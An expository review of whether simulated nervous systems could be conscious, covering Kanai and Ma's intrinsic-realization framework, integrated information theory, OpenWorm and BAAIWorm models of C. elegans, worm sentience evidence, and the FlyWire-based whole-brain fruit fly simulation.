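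Implementation does not specify where the corresponding states come from. With a clever enough code, an observer could group a system's physical states so that they track almost any computation, but the groups would exist only in the code. Intrinsic realization also requires the groups to be real distinctions in the machine, so that moving the machine from a state in one group to a state in another changes what it does next. Duplication adds the animal's material makeup, as a second living fly brain would. In Kanai and Ma's view, consciousness requires more than external simulation but less than duplication. If consciousness is computational at all, intrinsic realization is the relation that matters.

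They give several tests of whether a grouping belongs to the machine. Physical processes must carry the machine from group to group, interventions must have lawful effects, and renaming the variables must change nothing. The grouping must also be closed, meaning that the present group, the input and any intervention together determine the next group. Sorting a neuron's states into "spiking" and "silent" fails the closure test because it leaves out the voltage, the same omission that caused problems in calculating phi. A grouping that includes the voltage, and whatever else the program updates, can pass.

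A connectome stored on a disk fails functionalism's test because nothing in the file moves from one state to another. A laptop running the fly model comes closer to passing, because changing the stored voltage of one simulated neuron changes what the others do next.

### A machine with two variables

Kanai and Ma illustrate the difference between mechanism and behaviour with a system that has two variables, x and y, and an input u, each either 0 or 1. At every step the system follows two rules:

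next x = y

next y = x XOR u

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output is x. Suppose both variables, x and y, start at 0, and the input is 1 at step 0 and 0 from then on. At step 1, y becomes 1. At step 2, x becomes 1 and y returns to 0, and the 1 then alternates between them. From step 0, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

An engineer could build this system as a recurrent machine, which has one register for x and one for y and overwrites both at each step. The engineer could also build an unfolded circuit, which has separate components for every step: x₀ and y₀, then x₁ and y₁, and so on. Its signals only run forward, and each component computes its value once. For any input, the unfolded circuit gives the same output as the recurrent machine, up to the last step for which it has components. A lookup table stores the output for each history of inputs, and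 twenty steps of input allow more than a million histories. A recording stores the outputs of a single run.

A different input distinguishes the recording from the recurrent machine. If the input is also 1 at step 1, the recurrent machine's output stays at 1 from step 2 onwards, while the recording continues to alternate. Telling the other systems apart requires changing something inside them. Suppose an experimenter keeps the original input and holds y at 1 from step 3 onwards. In the recurrent machine this means fixing one register, and the output is then 1 at every step from step 4. In the unfolded circuit, fixing the component y₃ at 1 has no effect, because y₃ was already 1, so the output keeps alternating. Fixing y₄ at 1 as well reproduces the recurrent machine's output here, but only because the input stays at 0. To match the recurrent machine for any later input, the experimenter has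 to fix y₃, y₄, y₅ and every later y. The lookup table has no y to hold, and changing one of its entries changes the output for that history but no later outputs.

| System | Same output in the original run? | Same output for other inputs? | What holding y at 1 involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent machine | Yes | Yes | Fixing one register |
| Unfolded circuit | Yes | Yes, up to its last step | Fixing a separate component for every step |
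| Lookup table | Yes | Yes, for every stored history | Nothing corresponds to y |
| Recording | Yes | No | Nothing corresponds to y |

Some interventions, such as setting y to 0 at step 3 alone, stop the alternation in both the recurrent machine and the unfolded circuit. The two respond differently only when the experimenter holds y fixed over time, and even then the circuit responds as the machine does if fixing the whole row of y components counts as a single intervention. Kanai and Ma do not count it that way, since no single part of the circuit plays the role of y from step to step. They describe the circuit fairly, but this does not show that the difference matters for consciousness, a question they leave to theories such as recurrent processing theory. Circuits of this kind are also the basis of the unfolding argument, an objection to the testability of such theories.

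A real computer is harder to judge than the machine with two registers, because it copies a simulated neuron's voltage between main memory, caches and processor, and uses the same arithmetic circuits to update thousands of neurons in turn. Kanai and Ma accept states of a virtual machine, provided that the hardware physically realizes them. They do not say whether an ordinary stored-program computer does so for a simulated brain. Anyone who requires one lasting physical component per neuron, as in the two-register example, has reason to doubt that the laptop qualifies.

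### The preservation theorem

Kanai and Ma then define when a machine has the same organization as an animal. There must be a one-to-one matching between the animal's states and the machine's, and likewise between their inputs, the interventions on them and the internal quantities that one can read out. Let s be a state of the animal and h(s) the matching state of the machine. For every input and intervention, the matching must satisfy

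h(next state of the animal from s) = next state of the machine from h(s).

Letting the animal take a step and then translating its new state into a machine state must give the same result as translating its current state first and then letting the machine take the step. The readings of internal quantities must match too. If the animal's body or surroundings are part of the relevant organization, the machine must have counterparts of them.

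The theorem's two premises are that consciousness depends only on organization of this intrinsic kind and that the machine realizes the animal's organization. If both hold, the machine itself has the same consciousness-relevant properties as the animal. So if flies feel nothing, a machine that realizes a fly's organization also feels nothing.

Kanai and Ma admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions and that "the proof carries no hidden work". The substantive claims are in the first premise, which IIT and biological naturalism reject, and in the definition of realization. They describe the paper as a reframing of the question. It shows that nobody can infer that a machine lacks consciousness merely from the fact that it runs a simulation, so a critic has to name the missing structure. But somebody who thinks a particular machine is conscious has an equal burden of proof,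 and Kanai and Ma do not claim that any present computer meets their definition. They have also worked out the mathematics only for deterministic systems with finitely many states and discrete time steps, whereas a living fly is noisy and its voltages vary continuously.

The definition depends heavily on which interventions count as admissible. For example, an experimenter can freeze every simulated neuron at once by stopping the laptop's clock, but a fly has no part that would freeze all its neurons in this way. A strict one-to-one matching of interventions would therefore fail unless there is a reason to exclude the clock. Kanai and Ma say a system's own physical organization should determine which interventions are admissible, but in a laptop that organization includes the clock.

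Idle parts raise a related difficulty. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin asked why machinery that stays idle throughout a computation should affect whether the computation is conscious, just because it would have acted on different inputs. Kanai and Ma answer that only parts active in producing the present state count. The register for y counts because the recurrent machine reads and writes it at every step, whereas an idle part could be removed without changing the run. But so could a point neuron that never fires during the run. Kanai and Ma could reply that the program still updates the silent neuron's voltage, but they would then have to explain why updating a variable that affects nothing else makes it active. IIT avoids the problem because it counts silent neurons from the start.

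### The dispute with integrated information theory

Kanai and Ma agree with IIT that the structure responsible for consciousness must belong to the system itself, but they disagree about how to find it. They have two objections to analyses like the one by Findlay and colleagues. First, such an analysis starts by classifying the machine as a stored-program computer and takes its hardware elements as the units. Kanai and Ma regard this as an outside observer's choice. The machine's own units might be combinations of elements, such as weighted sums of several hardware variables. Second, the analysis relies on IIT's exclusion rule. Without that rule, a machine could support an experience at the coarse grain of its simulated neurons, whether or not its transistors support another at a finer grain. Kanai and Ma argue that IIT's conclusion about simulations depends on exclusion, but they do not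 claim that exclusion is false.

IIT's proponents had largely answered the point about units before Kanai and Ma made it. In IIT 4.0, as Albantakis and colleagues set it out, the right grain is the one with the highest small phi, so the theorist does not choose it. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) even predicts that the units of a complex will typically be large, each made of many smaller units. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) gives an example in which treating two units as one raises small phi only if a parameter affecting the system's determinism is between about 0.1 and 0.5. But Kanai and Ma's weighted sums would have to meet IIT's condition that a large unit be integrated itself, and several sums that draw on the same transistors would probably fail it, as the registers of the toy computer did. So although IIT does not simply assume that hardware elements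 are the right units, it does assume that larger units must be integrated, which a functionalist has no obvious reason to accept.

IIT has two defences of exclusion. In their overview *Integrated Information Theory* (2025), Tononi and Boly derive the rule from the axiom that every experience is definite. For example, a person's visual experience includes the whole visual field and does not extend to the back of the head. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) relies on a principle of economy. If the units of a complex are minicolumns of 100 to 1,000 neurons, then single neurons cannot also be units of it, because causal power would then be "multiplied for free".

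In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo objects that IIT does not justify exclusion. The axiom may show that each experience has limits, but that does not justify exclusion, because two overlapping experiences in the same brain would each have limits and neither subject would notice the other. The argument from economy is better, but it assumes that causal power at two grains would have to be added together. If the two grains are two descriptions of the same power, there is nothing to add. Without exclusion, however, a human brain might have a separate experience at each grain, such as neurons, minicolumns and regions. Kanai and Ma would then need another rule for counting subjects, and they have not proposed one.

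### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Functionalists also have an argument that IIT must be wrong about simulated brains. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every input as the neurons did. The person's functional organization and behaviour stay the same throughout. If the final silicon brain has no experience, then experience either vanished when a single chip went in, which would be a sharper break than any known fundamental law allows, or faded gradually. If it faded, the person would, halfway through, see a tepid pink but sincerely report a bright red, and would be wrong about all such experiences while reasoning perfectly well. In a second version, a switch alternates between a neural circuit and its silicon copy. If the two produced different experiences, the person's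 experience could jump between red and blue without the person noticing. Chalmers finds both the fading and the unnoticed jumps so implausible that he expects the silicon brain to have the original experiences, though he offers this as a plausibility argument and not as proof.

A defender of IIT could accept this for chips that keep the brain's physical wiring, since they might also keep its phi. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Murray Shanahan therefore has an external computer take over the connections as well as the neurons, until no physical feedback loops remain in the brain. He imagines Tononi unknowingly undergoing this. The resulting "Twin Tononi" still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. Shown a scan of his inactive neurons, he must either deny his own consciousness or give up his objection to functionalism, and Shanahan expects him to give up the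 objection. Shanahan's deeper point is that Tononi and his twin make the same claims through matching causal chains in which phi plays no part, so it is hard to see how Tononi could know that he is conscious if his twin's identical certainty is mistaken.

Tononi and Boly, defending IIT, accept this result. They write that present-day computers could become functionally equivalent to people without experiencing anything, which they call "doing without being", so on their theory the twin's sincere reports are false. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) counts this split between experience and cognition as a problem for IIT, and accepting it does not answer Shanahan's question about self-knowledge. Chalmers's argument also has limits. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that its conclusion is compatible with laws of nature under which only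 neurons and similar cells can realize the necessary organization. The argument gets most of its force from the implausibility of a rational person being wrong about their own experience. Flies and worms do not report their experiences or, as far as anyone knows, make judgements about them, so the argument gives much weaker support for conclusions about machines that simulate them.

### How much detail is enough?

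Chalmers says that two systems have the same experiences if they share their functional organization "at a fine enough grain", meaning fine enough to determine behavioural capacities and dispositions. He thinks the level of neurons probably suffices for a human brain, and that a coarser level might. This standard could be very lenient for small animals, because a model with a few dozen variables would meet it if it reproduced everything a worm does, even without representing most of the worm's neurons. Other functionalists would require more. Farisco and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats functional similarity as a matter of degree, which leaves open how much similarity consciousness requires.

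A system can have several groupings of states, some coarse and some fine, that pass all of Kanai and Ma's tests, and their theorem applies only after somebody has fixed the grain. One could choose the grain with the most integrated information, as IIT does, or the one with the most effective information, a measure of how much an intervention on the present state reveals about the next. Kanai and Ma leave the choice between such criteria open.

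In Ma and Kanai's account, the grain of description depends on both the observer and the system. The observer is free to choose the labels, which make no difference. Researchers also choose where the system ends, which variables to describe and which interventions to consider, but experiments can prove these choices wrong. For example, if a model describes the fly's neurons only by their firing rates, and silencing a neuron in a living fly has effects that firing rates cannot predict, the model has left something out. Once researchers have made those choices and set a criterion, the system's dynamics determine the grain. The criterion, however, depends on what one takes consciousness to be. A workspace theorist might accept point neurons that carry a broadcast, while a theorist who thinks consciousness depends on molecular chemistry would reject every model that leaves the chemistry out.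 Behavioural experiments alone cannot show which theorist is right, because both can accept the same results.

No model will match its animal exactly at any useful grain, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate version of their theorem. It assumes that one can measure how far apart two systems are in their organization and how far apart they are in their experience. It also assumes stability, meaning that there is some fixed number L for which

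difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organization.

Under the stability assumption, if the organizations of the fly and the machine differ by less than a small amount ε, their experiences differ by less than Lε, where L is a constant. Without that assumption, a tiny error in the model could make the difference between rich experience and none, so a close match in organization would not guarantee similar experience.

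Nobody has tested this assumption, and a test would require a measure of experience that does not already depend on one of the competing theories. Chalmers's remark that the known fundamental laws are continuous lends it some support, but not enough, because a continuous quantity can still change more steeply than L allows. Under IIT, the assumption may well be false. In Tononi and Koch's example of five small groups that form five complexes, slightly stronger links between the groups could at some point give the whole network more integrated information than any of its parts, and one experience would abruptly replace five minor ones. Kanai and Ma allow for such cases by saying that if small physical differences have large effects on experience, the measure of organization must include them. But this makes the assumption hard to refute, since one can answer any counterexample by adding variables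 to the measure.

Modellers choose how much detail to include based on the available data, the computing power required and the behaviour they want to explain. The fly model, for instance, leaves out gap junctions for lack of data. Whether that omission makes a difference to consciousness depends on the size of L and on which theory's measure is used.

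## OpenWorm and the 302 neurons of C. elegans

*Caenorhabditis elegans* gives modellers their best chance of copying a whole nervous system. The worm is about a millimetre long, and an adult hermaphrodite, the usual laboratory form, has 302 neurons. Biologists can identify the same neuron from one worm to the next, and they have had a wiring diagram since 1986. No simulation so far reproduces more than a small part of what a living worm does, which suggests that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to recreate an animal in a computer.

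### The wiring diagram and its revisions

In 2011 *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* revised the incomplete 1986 map, and a laboratory at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine later compiled a more complete one. *The Conscious Nematode* (Becerra, Calixto and Orio, 2023) gives the current counts for the hermaphrodite as about 8,000 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions and 1,410 junctions between neurons and muscles.

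*What if worms were sentient?* (Zalucki, Brown and Key, 2023) reports that about 800 connections occur in all adult worms and about as many vary from animal to animal. Most of the variable connections consist of only a few synapses. A model copied from one worm's map therefore includes some connections that other worms may lack, and a model limited to the shared connections omits the kind of weak connections found in every real worm.

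### How OpenWorm built its worm

OpenWorm began in 2011. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) report in *OpenWorm* that by 2018 more than 90 volunteers in 16 countries had contributed to the project without central funding. The project's contributors decided to combine existing models and to include nothing smaller than ion channels.

The nervous system comes from c302, a program described by Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018). It generates a model after the user chooses which neurons to include, from a single circuit to all 302, and one of four levels of detail. At level A every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Level B adds gap junctions and a variable that tracks how active each neuron has been. At level C a neuron has ion channels but no shape, and at level D it has both.

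The default settings rely on rough rules at every level. All neurons share one set of electrical properties, and all muscle cells share another. A synapse inhibits its target if the sending neuron releases the neurotransmitter GABA and otherwise excites it, a rule Gleeson and colleagues call a first approximation. The strength of a connection is the number of contacts multiplied by a fixed conductance, so in one example 13 contacts of 0.01 nanosiemens each give 0.13 nanosiemens. Better values are hard to get because, as Sarma and colleagues found, electrical recordings exist for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels. The volunteers have to model the rest on related channels in other animals.

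A second program, Sibernetic, simulates the body and the liquid or gel around it as a large number of particles. At each time step it estimates the density around each particle from its neighbours and adjusts the pressures to keep the density nearly constant, because water hardly compresses. The c302 program calculates the voltages of the neurons and muscle cells and the calcium level in each muscle cell. Sibernetic turns the calcium levels into contractions, which bend the body against the fluid. In the 2018 version signals travelled only in this direction, so nothing that happened to the simulated body could affect the neurons.

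### What the joined parts do

Gleeson and colleagues tested c302 on forward crawling, in which waves of muscle contraction travel from the worm's head to its tail. They simulated 39 neurons and 96 muscle cells for five seconds. The waves appeared, but the team had supplied much of what produced them. They injected rhythmic currents into the head muscles and into the first two motor neurons of the chain, where the currents stood in for a pattern generator that they assumed the worm has. They also used a steady current to keep the neurons that command forward movement active. The team chose which connections excite and which inhibit so that crawling would result, gave every synapse the same weight, and added links between neighbouring motor neurons to imitate the worm's sense of its own bending.

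The simulation therefore shows that a circuit arranged roughly like the worm's can pass a rhythm along the body, but not where the rhythm comes from. Kim and Shlizerman (2018), in *Dynamic Worm*, found a related difficulty in another model with a nervous system and a body. They obtained coherent crawling and turning only when they stimulated precise combinations of sensory neurons and interneurons, the cells that link sensory neurons to motor neurons.

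Sarma and colleagues write that people often ask when OpenWorm can "turn the simulation on". They answer that prototype code already runs, but that its level of detail is "inadequate for biological research". OpenWorm's website timeline dates the first movements driven by simulated neurons to 2018, work on cellular processes to 2020 and work on genetic data to 2023. The data remain scattered. In *CeDNe*, Moza and Zhang (2025) introduced software to combine the worm's wiring, gene activity and neural recordings, citing the lack of a common framework. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues that a whole-worm model would require several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated in many animals, and that the tools for this now exist.

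### Robots with a worm's wiring

Engineers have also connected simulated worm networks to robots. OpenWorm's own robot has nine segments, each on a pair of unpowered wheels, and motors bend the joints so that it slides forward like a snake. Sarma and colleagues describe it mainly as a teaching tool, and in 2018 its makers were still working on getting it to seek food and respond to touch.

*Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot Driven by the Neural Circuits* describes a more ambitious machine, a legged robot steered by a simulation of the worm's entire nervous system. Worms have no legs, so their wiring cannot contain a pattern for stepping. The engineers had to design the robot's movements and decide how activity in the network would control them. The wiring could at most explain when the robot turns and in which direction, and even that depends on the equations and connection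 strengths the engineers chose for the neurons. A robot that turns away from an obstacle is therefore poor evidence that anything in it works as a worm does. A fair test would be to shuffle the connections and change nothing else. If the robot still found its way, the engineers' design would explain its success.

### BAAIWorm

In December 2024, a team led by Lei Ma published a newer model, BAAIWorm, in *Nature Computational Science* (National Biomedical Imaging Center, *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*). It includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, which the team selected because earlier studies had linked them to sensation and movement. Each is a multicompartment neuron with a realistic shape. The simulated neurons move the body, and the movement changes what the sensory neurons detect, which is feedback that OpenWorm's 2018 version lacked. The simulated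 worm approached an attractive source along a zigzag path, much as living worms do.

The Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025) includes an extract from the paper that describes how the team built the network. They first assembled the neurons and their connections from anatomical and electrical data. At that stage the model matched a worm's structure but not its activity. They then optimized it to produce realistic activity across the network. The anatomy limited which neurons could affect each other, but the realistic activity came from fitting. Other settings might have fitted equally well, and one zigzag path is not enough to tell which settings a real worm has.

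### What the map leaves out

One difficulty is that the connectome shows which neurons are connected by synapses but not which receptors the receiving neurons have. Under c302's rule for excitation and inhibition, the neuron SAAD excites every neuron it contacts because it releases acetylcholine. But one of these, the sensory neuron OLL, has an acetylcholine receptor that lets in chloride, which inhibits the cell. When experimenters activated SAAD in living worms, OLL's activity fell.

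Many worm neurons also differ from textbook neurons in that they don't need spikes to signal. Their voltage changes smoothly, and the amount of neurotransmitter they release changes with it. Gleeson and colleagues say that continuously transmitting synapses describe the worm better than spike-triggered ones. They offer variants of levels C and D with continuous synapses, but the standard versions use spike-triggered ones.

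The third omission is signalling by neuropeptides. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) mapped this second network in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. A map based on gene activity shows which neurons could make a peptide and which could detect it, but only an experiment can show that a signal passes between them.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton measured how activating one neuron affects the others, covering almost every neuron in the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons contain a light-sensitive protein, coloured markers that identify each cell, and an indicator that glows more brightly as calcium rises, a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds, a laser activated a single neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while a microscope recorded the others. They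 used 113 awake but immobilized worms, each for up to 40 minutes.

They recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and measured 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of those possible. Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs (6 per cent) were functionally connected, meaning activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. About 11 per cent of these effects were inhibitory. A direct synapse made a response more likely, but a separate test provided evidence that a large fraction of the directly wired pairs had no meaningful response.

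A signal can also travel through intermediate neurons, so Randi and colleagues did not simply compare their results with synapse counts. They built a simulation from the connectome, with strengths based on the anatomy and signs based on gene activity, and stimulated the same neurons in it. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones. Over all pairs, however, the agreement was poor. They measured it with

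R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean response).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0. The team then fitted the strength and sign of every existing connection to the measurements, without allowing new connections. The agreement improved but remained poor, so wrong strengths and signs were probably not the whole problem.

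To look for signals outside the wiring, the team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides and some other transmitters from containers called dense-core vesicles. The mutants' responses matched the anatomy somewhat better, as expected if normal worms also use routes missing from the map. In normal worms, for example, a neuron called RID strongly activated three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection, and in the mutants these responses were weaker or absent. The team identified 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, and their signals were about as fast as the others. *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, the 2022 preprint, describes the number of such pairs as striking because any two neurons are at most four steps apart in the wiring.

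For each pair of neurons, the team used the measurements to calculate a kernel, a function that converts activity in the first neuron into the expected activity in the second. A simulation based on these kernels reproduced the correlations between neurons' activity in undisturbed worms more closely than the connectome-based simulation did, especially when the team drove only six neurons in the simulations.

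Anatomy may still be useful despite these results. The comparison used one simulation with common assumptions about timing and cell properties, and Randi and colleagues acknowledge that errors in those assumptions would add to the mismatch. The added genes slowed their worms to an average of 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 in ordinary worms. The researchers activated only one neuron at a time, and responses varied between trials. But some discrepancies, such as RID's influence, are visible without any simulation.

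For a functionalist, this is close to the right kind of test. Kanai and Ma require a machine to respond to interventions as the animal does, but here the same intervention produced different results in the worm and the model. Smaller models may do better. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, modellers likewise stimulated each neuron of a core movement circuit in turn and compared the results with the Princeton map. Without stimulation, their network settled into a state that favours forward movement, a bias earlier work had found in the living worm.

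### Is the living worm conscious?

For a functionalist, even a perfect copy of the worm would be conscious only if the worm is. Becerra and colleagues reviewed the evidence for what they call minimal consciousness, the bare presence of some experience, and grouped it under six criteria from the literature.

| Criterion | Found in the worm? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct global states | Yes | Network-wide activity during movement; sleep; altered behaviour under some anaesthetics |
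| Integration of information | Yes | Cells and circuits that combine touch, chemicals and temperature; positive integrated information in a model |
| Flexible evaluation | Perhaps | Preferences that change with hunger and experience; some second-order learning |
| Sense of body and self | Perhaps | Copies of motor commands that reach sensory processing; responses to other worms' pheromones |
| Representation of the world | Not known | Little sign of an internal map |
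| Selective attention | Not known | None cited |

Worms learn to stop responding to repeated gentle touch, and they can learn to avoid harmful bacteria that previously attracted them. A worm that spends 15 minutes or more in a salt gradient without food starts avoiding salt instead of seeking it, but for less than five minutes. Worms failed to learn in trace conditioning, in which a gap separates a signal from the event it predicts. Some researchers regard this ability as a mark of consciousness because the animal has to retain the signal after it has ended. The test comes from the theory of unlimited associative learning, which treats success as evidence of consciousness but does not treat failure as evidence against it.

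Worms also sleep, both for about two hours at the end of each larval stage and after stress. They take up a typical posture, become harder to rouse, and make up for disturbed developmental sleep later. About three quarters of the neurons that are active in a waking worm fall silent. The anaesthetics isoflurane and ketamine affect worms in a dose-dependent way, but propofol, the drug with the most evidence for causing unconsciousness in people, does not. These parallels show that the worm's nervous system has distinct global states, but not that a waking worm experiences anything, because a drug that silences neurons would stop even an animal without experiences from moving.

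Theories of consciousness draw different conclusions from the same facts about the worm. Under IIT, the worm very likely has some integrated information because its nervous system contains many loops. A workspace theorist could point to the interneurons, which are densely connected to each other and form a bottleneck between sensation and movement, but would still need evidence of ignition and broadcast. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that worms have no experience, since worms search at random and lack an integrated model of their body in space. Zalucki and colleagues reply that worms can learn to reach food in a T-shaped maze and still go there after the experimenter removes the food cues. Becerra and colleagues add that a fruit fly larva searches much as a worm does, although several theories count flies as conscious.

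### When a worm passes the test for pain

In 2022 Crump and colleagues proposed eight criteria for judging whether animals such as crabs are sentient. Zalucki and colleagues judge that the worm meets five of them. It has receptors for harmful stimuli and brain regions that combine the senses, drugs alter its responses to harm, it learns by association, and it makes motivational trade-offs, such as crossing a repellent barrier to reach food. Crump and colleagues rated some crabs and lobsters as highly likely to be sentient based on three criteria.

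The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that the worm's success on markers of pain discredits the markers, rather than showing that worms probably feel pain. Zalucki and colleagues make a similar argument about trade-offs. They assume for the sake of argument that worms are sentient, and look for the neurons that are necessary and sufficient for a hungry worm to tolerate an unpleasant smell when food is at stake. Two sensory neurons and three interneurons are enough. Similar circuits occur in the human spinal cord, retina and primary visual cortex, regions that they regard as neither necessary nor sufficient for experience. They therefore conclude that trade-offs are no sign of experience in worms.

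This argument is stronger evidence against using trade-offs as a marker of experience than against experience in the worm. Five neurons may be enough to produce the trade-off while the rest of the nervous system supports an accompanying experience. Zalucki and colleagues also question whether experience explains any behaviour once its circuit is known. By that reasoning, human trade-offs would be equally poor evidence of feeling once someone had traced the neurons involved. But the argument shows that a simple mechanism can produce a trade-off, so a trade-off in a simulated worm would give no reason to think that the worm felt hunger or disgust.

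### Integrated information in a six-node worm

The positive integrated information in the table comes from a model that Antonopoulos and colleagues published in 2016. The full network has too many possible states to calculate its phi. According to Becerra and colleagues, the team grouped 277 neurons into densely connected communities and reduced these to a network of six nodes. Each node was an identical Hindmarsh–Rose neuron, a standard set of equations that produces spikes and bursts. The team simulated this network and calculated its φ_AR, where AR stands for autoregressive.

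Roughly, φ_AR is

(how well the whole network's past predicts its present) − (the sum of how well each part's past predicts that part's own present).

The analyst uses linear regression to estimate these predictions from recorded activity, then chooses the division of the network that gives the smallest difference after correcting for the sizes of the parts. Antonopoulos and colleagues found a positive value, so the six nodes together carried information that the parts did not carry separately.

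φ_AR can be positive when IIT's phi is zero. Suppose neuron X fires at random, and neuron Y usually copies it one step later but sends nothing back. Neither neuron's past predicts its own future, but X's past predicts Y's future well, so φ_AR is positive. IIT's small phi for the pair is zero because Y does not influence X. Also, observing the network as it runs is enough to calculate φ_AR but not IIT's phi.

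φ_AR also doesn't measure any property of the computer that ran the simulation. A laptop and a supercomputer that produced the same activity would give the same φ_AR, and so would a saved file of that activity. Under IIT, whether the machine is conscious depends on its circuits, as the analysis of the toy computer showed. The result is at best indirect evidence about the living worm, since six identical spiking units stand in for 277 different neurons, many of which signal without spikes. The Princeton experiments are closer to what IIT needs, because they set a neuron's state and record the effects, including those of neuropeptides, but they change one neuron at a time, and IIT requires every combination.

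### Two reasons to deny the simulated worm experience

In 2016 a subscriber to OpenWorm's mailing list asked whether the simulated worm was conscious. A reply in the thread, *Is the OpenWorm conscious?*, said that it works by an input-output mechanism and is "simply a program". A functionalist would not accept this reason, because a living worm also turns inputs into outputs, but can still conclude on two better grounds that the simulation is not conscious.

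One reason to doubt that a simulated C. elegans is conscious is that the copy is poor. Models built from the connectome predict badly how activity in one neuron affects the others, and they mostly omit the neuropeptides. This doubt applies to the models and the machines that run them, and it leaves open whether living worms feel anything. It weakens as the models get better at reproducing the worm's responses to interventions, though how close a copy must be depends on which of the worm's computations matter for consciousness, if any do.

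The worm may also have no experience to copy. If it has none, then on functionalist premises neither does a machine that only reproduces the worm's organization, however exactly. Better simulations would not weaken this doubt, because it concerns the animal itself. Someone would have to show that living worms have experiences, and Irvine and Zalucki et al. no longer trust the tests that might have shown this.

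## The whole-brain fruit fly model built from FlyWire

The fruit fly is a better case than the worm for asking what follows about consciousness when a simulation works. A model built almost entirely from a wiring diagram correctly predicts the results of many experiments on living flies, and biologists have more reason to suspect experience in an insect than in a worm.

### From synapse counts to a running model

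Shiu and colleagues built their model before FlyWire's map was finished, so they used an earlier release with 127,400 proofread neurons instead of the final 139,255. Two neurons often share many synapses, so engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, who later moved the model to neuromorphic chips, merged about 50 million synapses into about 15 million connections, each labeled with its number of synapses. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* reports that most connections have fewer than 100 synapses, but the strongest excitatory one has 1,897 and the strongest inhibitory one has 2,405. One neuron receives input from 10,356 others.

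In the model of Shiu and colleagues, each neuron has two changing quantities, both in millivolts: its voltage v and its recent input g. They follow the equations

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The first equation pulls the voltage towards a level that lies g above the resting voltage, or below it if g is negative. The second makes the input fade. When a neuron fires, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds a weight to the g of every neuron it contacts:

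weight = (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1) × W_syn

The sign is +1 if the sending neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. W_syn is the same constant for every synapse in the brain. After a spike, the voltage stays briefly at the resting level. Every neuron has the same settings.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage, also the voltage after a spike | −52 mV |
| Threshold | −45 mV |
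| T, the time constant of the voltage | 20 ms |
| τ, the time constant of the input | 5 ms |
| Pause after a spike | 2.2 ms |
| Delay between a spike and its effect | 1.8 ms |
| W_syn | 0.275 mV |

Shiu and colleagues took all of these values except W_syn, the model's only free parameter, from earlier work on flies. They set W_syn so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second produced about 80 per cent of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. The model therefore predicts which neurons carry the sugar signal to MN9, but the strength of MN9's response to sugar is an input.

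### How many synapses make a neuron fire

The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, and 7 divided by 0.275 is a little over 25, which suggests that 26 simultaneous inputs would make a neuron fire. The equations give a much higher number, because a spike adds its weight to g and not directly to the voltage, and g fades faster than the voltage can follow it. If a neuron is at rest and its g suddenly jumps to g₀, its voltage t milliseconds later is above rest by

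(g₀ / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)).

The voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds, at only 0.157 times g₀. For it to reach 7 millivolts, g₀ must be about 44.4 millivolts, which takes 162 excitatory synapses active at the same moment. One spike can therefore make a resting neuron fire only through an unusually strong connection. Otherwise, several input neurons must fire close together, or the same ones must fire repeatedly.

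Fewer synapses are enough when the senders fire repeatedly. The average value of g is the product of the number of synapses, 0.275 millivolts, the senders' firing rate and 0.005 seconds. At 100 spikes per second and without inhibition, 51 synapses are needed to keep this average at 7 millivolts.

### Testing the model against living flies

Shiu and colleagues started with feeding because the map contains the whole path from the taste neurons to the motor neurons of the proboscis. Many other behaviours depend on neurons that run from the brain towards the body, which the FlyWire images show only in part. The team made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head fire at random, at average rates of 10 to 200 spikes per second, and ran 30 one-second simulations for each condition. 45 neurons responded at the lowest rate and 455 at the highest. The motor neuron MN9 fired more on the opposite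 side than on the stimulated side, which matches earlier observations that a fly bends its proboscis towards food it has tasted on one side.

To test whether this depended on the fly's wiring, the team shuffled the weights among the connections. The worm-driven robots need the same kind of control. With the real weights, MN9 fired in every simulation in which the sugar neurons fired at 100 spikes per second. With shuffled weights, it fired in 1 of 100. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the real wiring if W_syn kept the value tuned on that wiring, but it still shows that the overall mix of strong and weak connections is not enough to make MN9 fire reliably.

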